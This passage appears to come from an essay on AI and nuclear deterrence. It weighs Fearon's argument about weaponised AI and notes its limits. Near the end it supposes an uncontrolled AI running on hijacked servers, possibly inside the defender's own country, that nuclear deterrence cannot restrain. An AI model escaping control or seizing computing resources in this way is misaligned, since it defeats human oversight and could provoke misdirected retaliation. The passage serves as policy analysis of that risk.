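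Leaders might not accept Fearon's reasoning. Mueller points out that a state could attack because it believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if that was technically impossible.

The more serious limit is that Fearon's argument covers only weaponised AI, and he says he has no considered views on AI systems that act on their own. His advice to isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks would help keep out any intruder, but nuclear deterrence works on governments that aim to hold territory and keep their cities. An uncontrolled AI on hijacked servers may have neither aim, and the servers may be in the defender's own country. A government would still have nuclear weapons to use against a country it wrongly blamed for the AI's actions.
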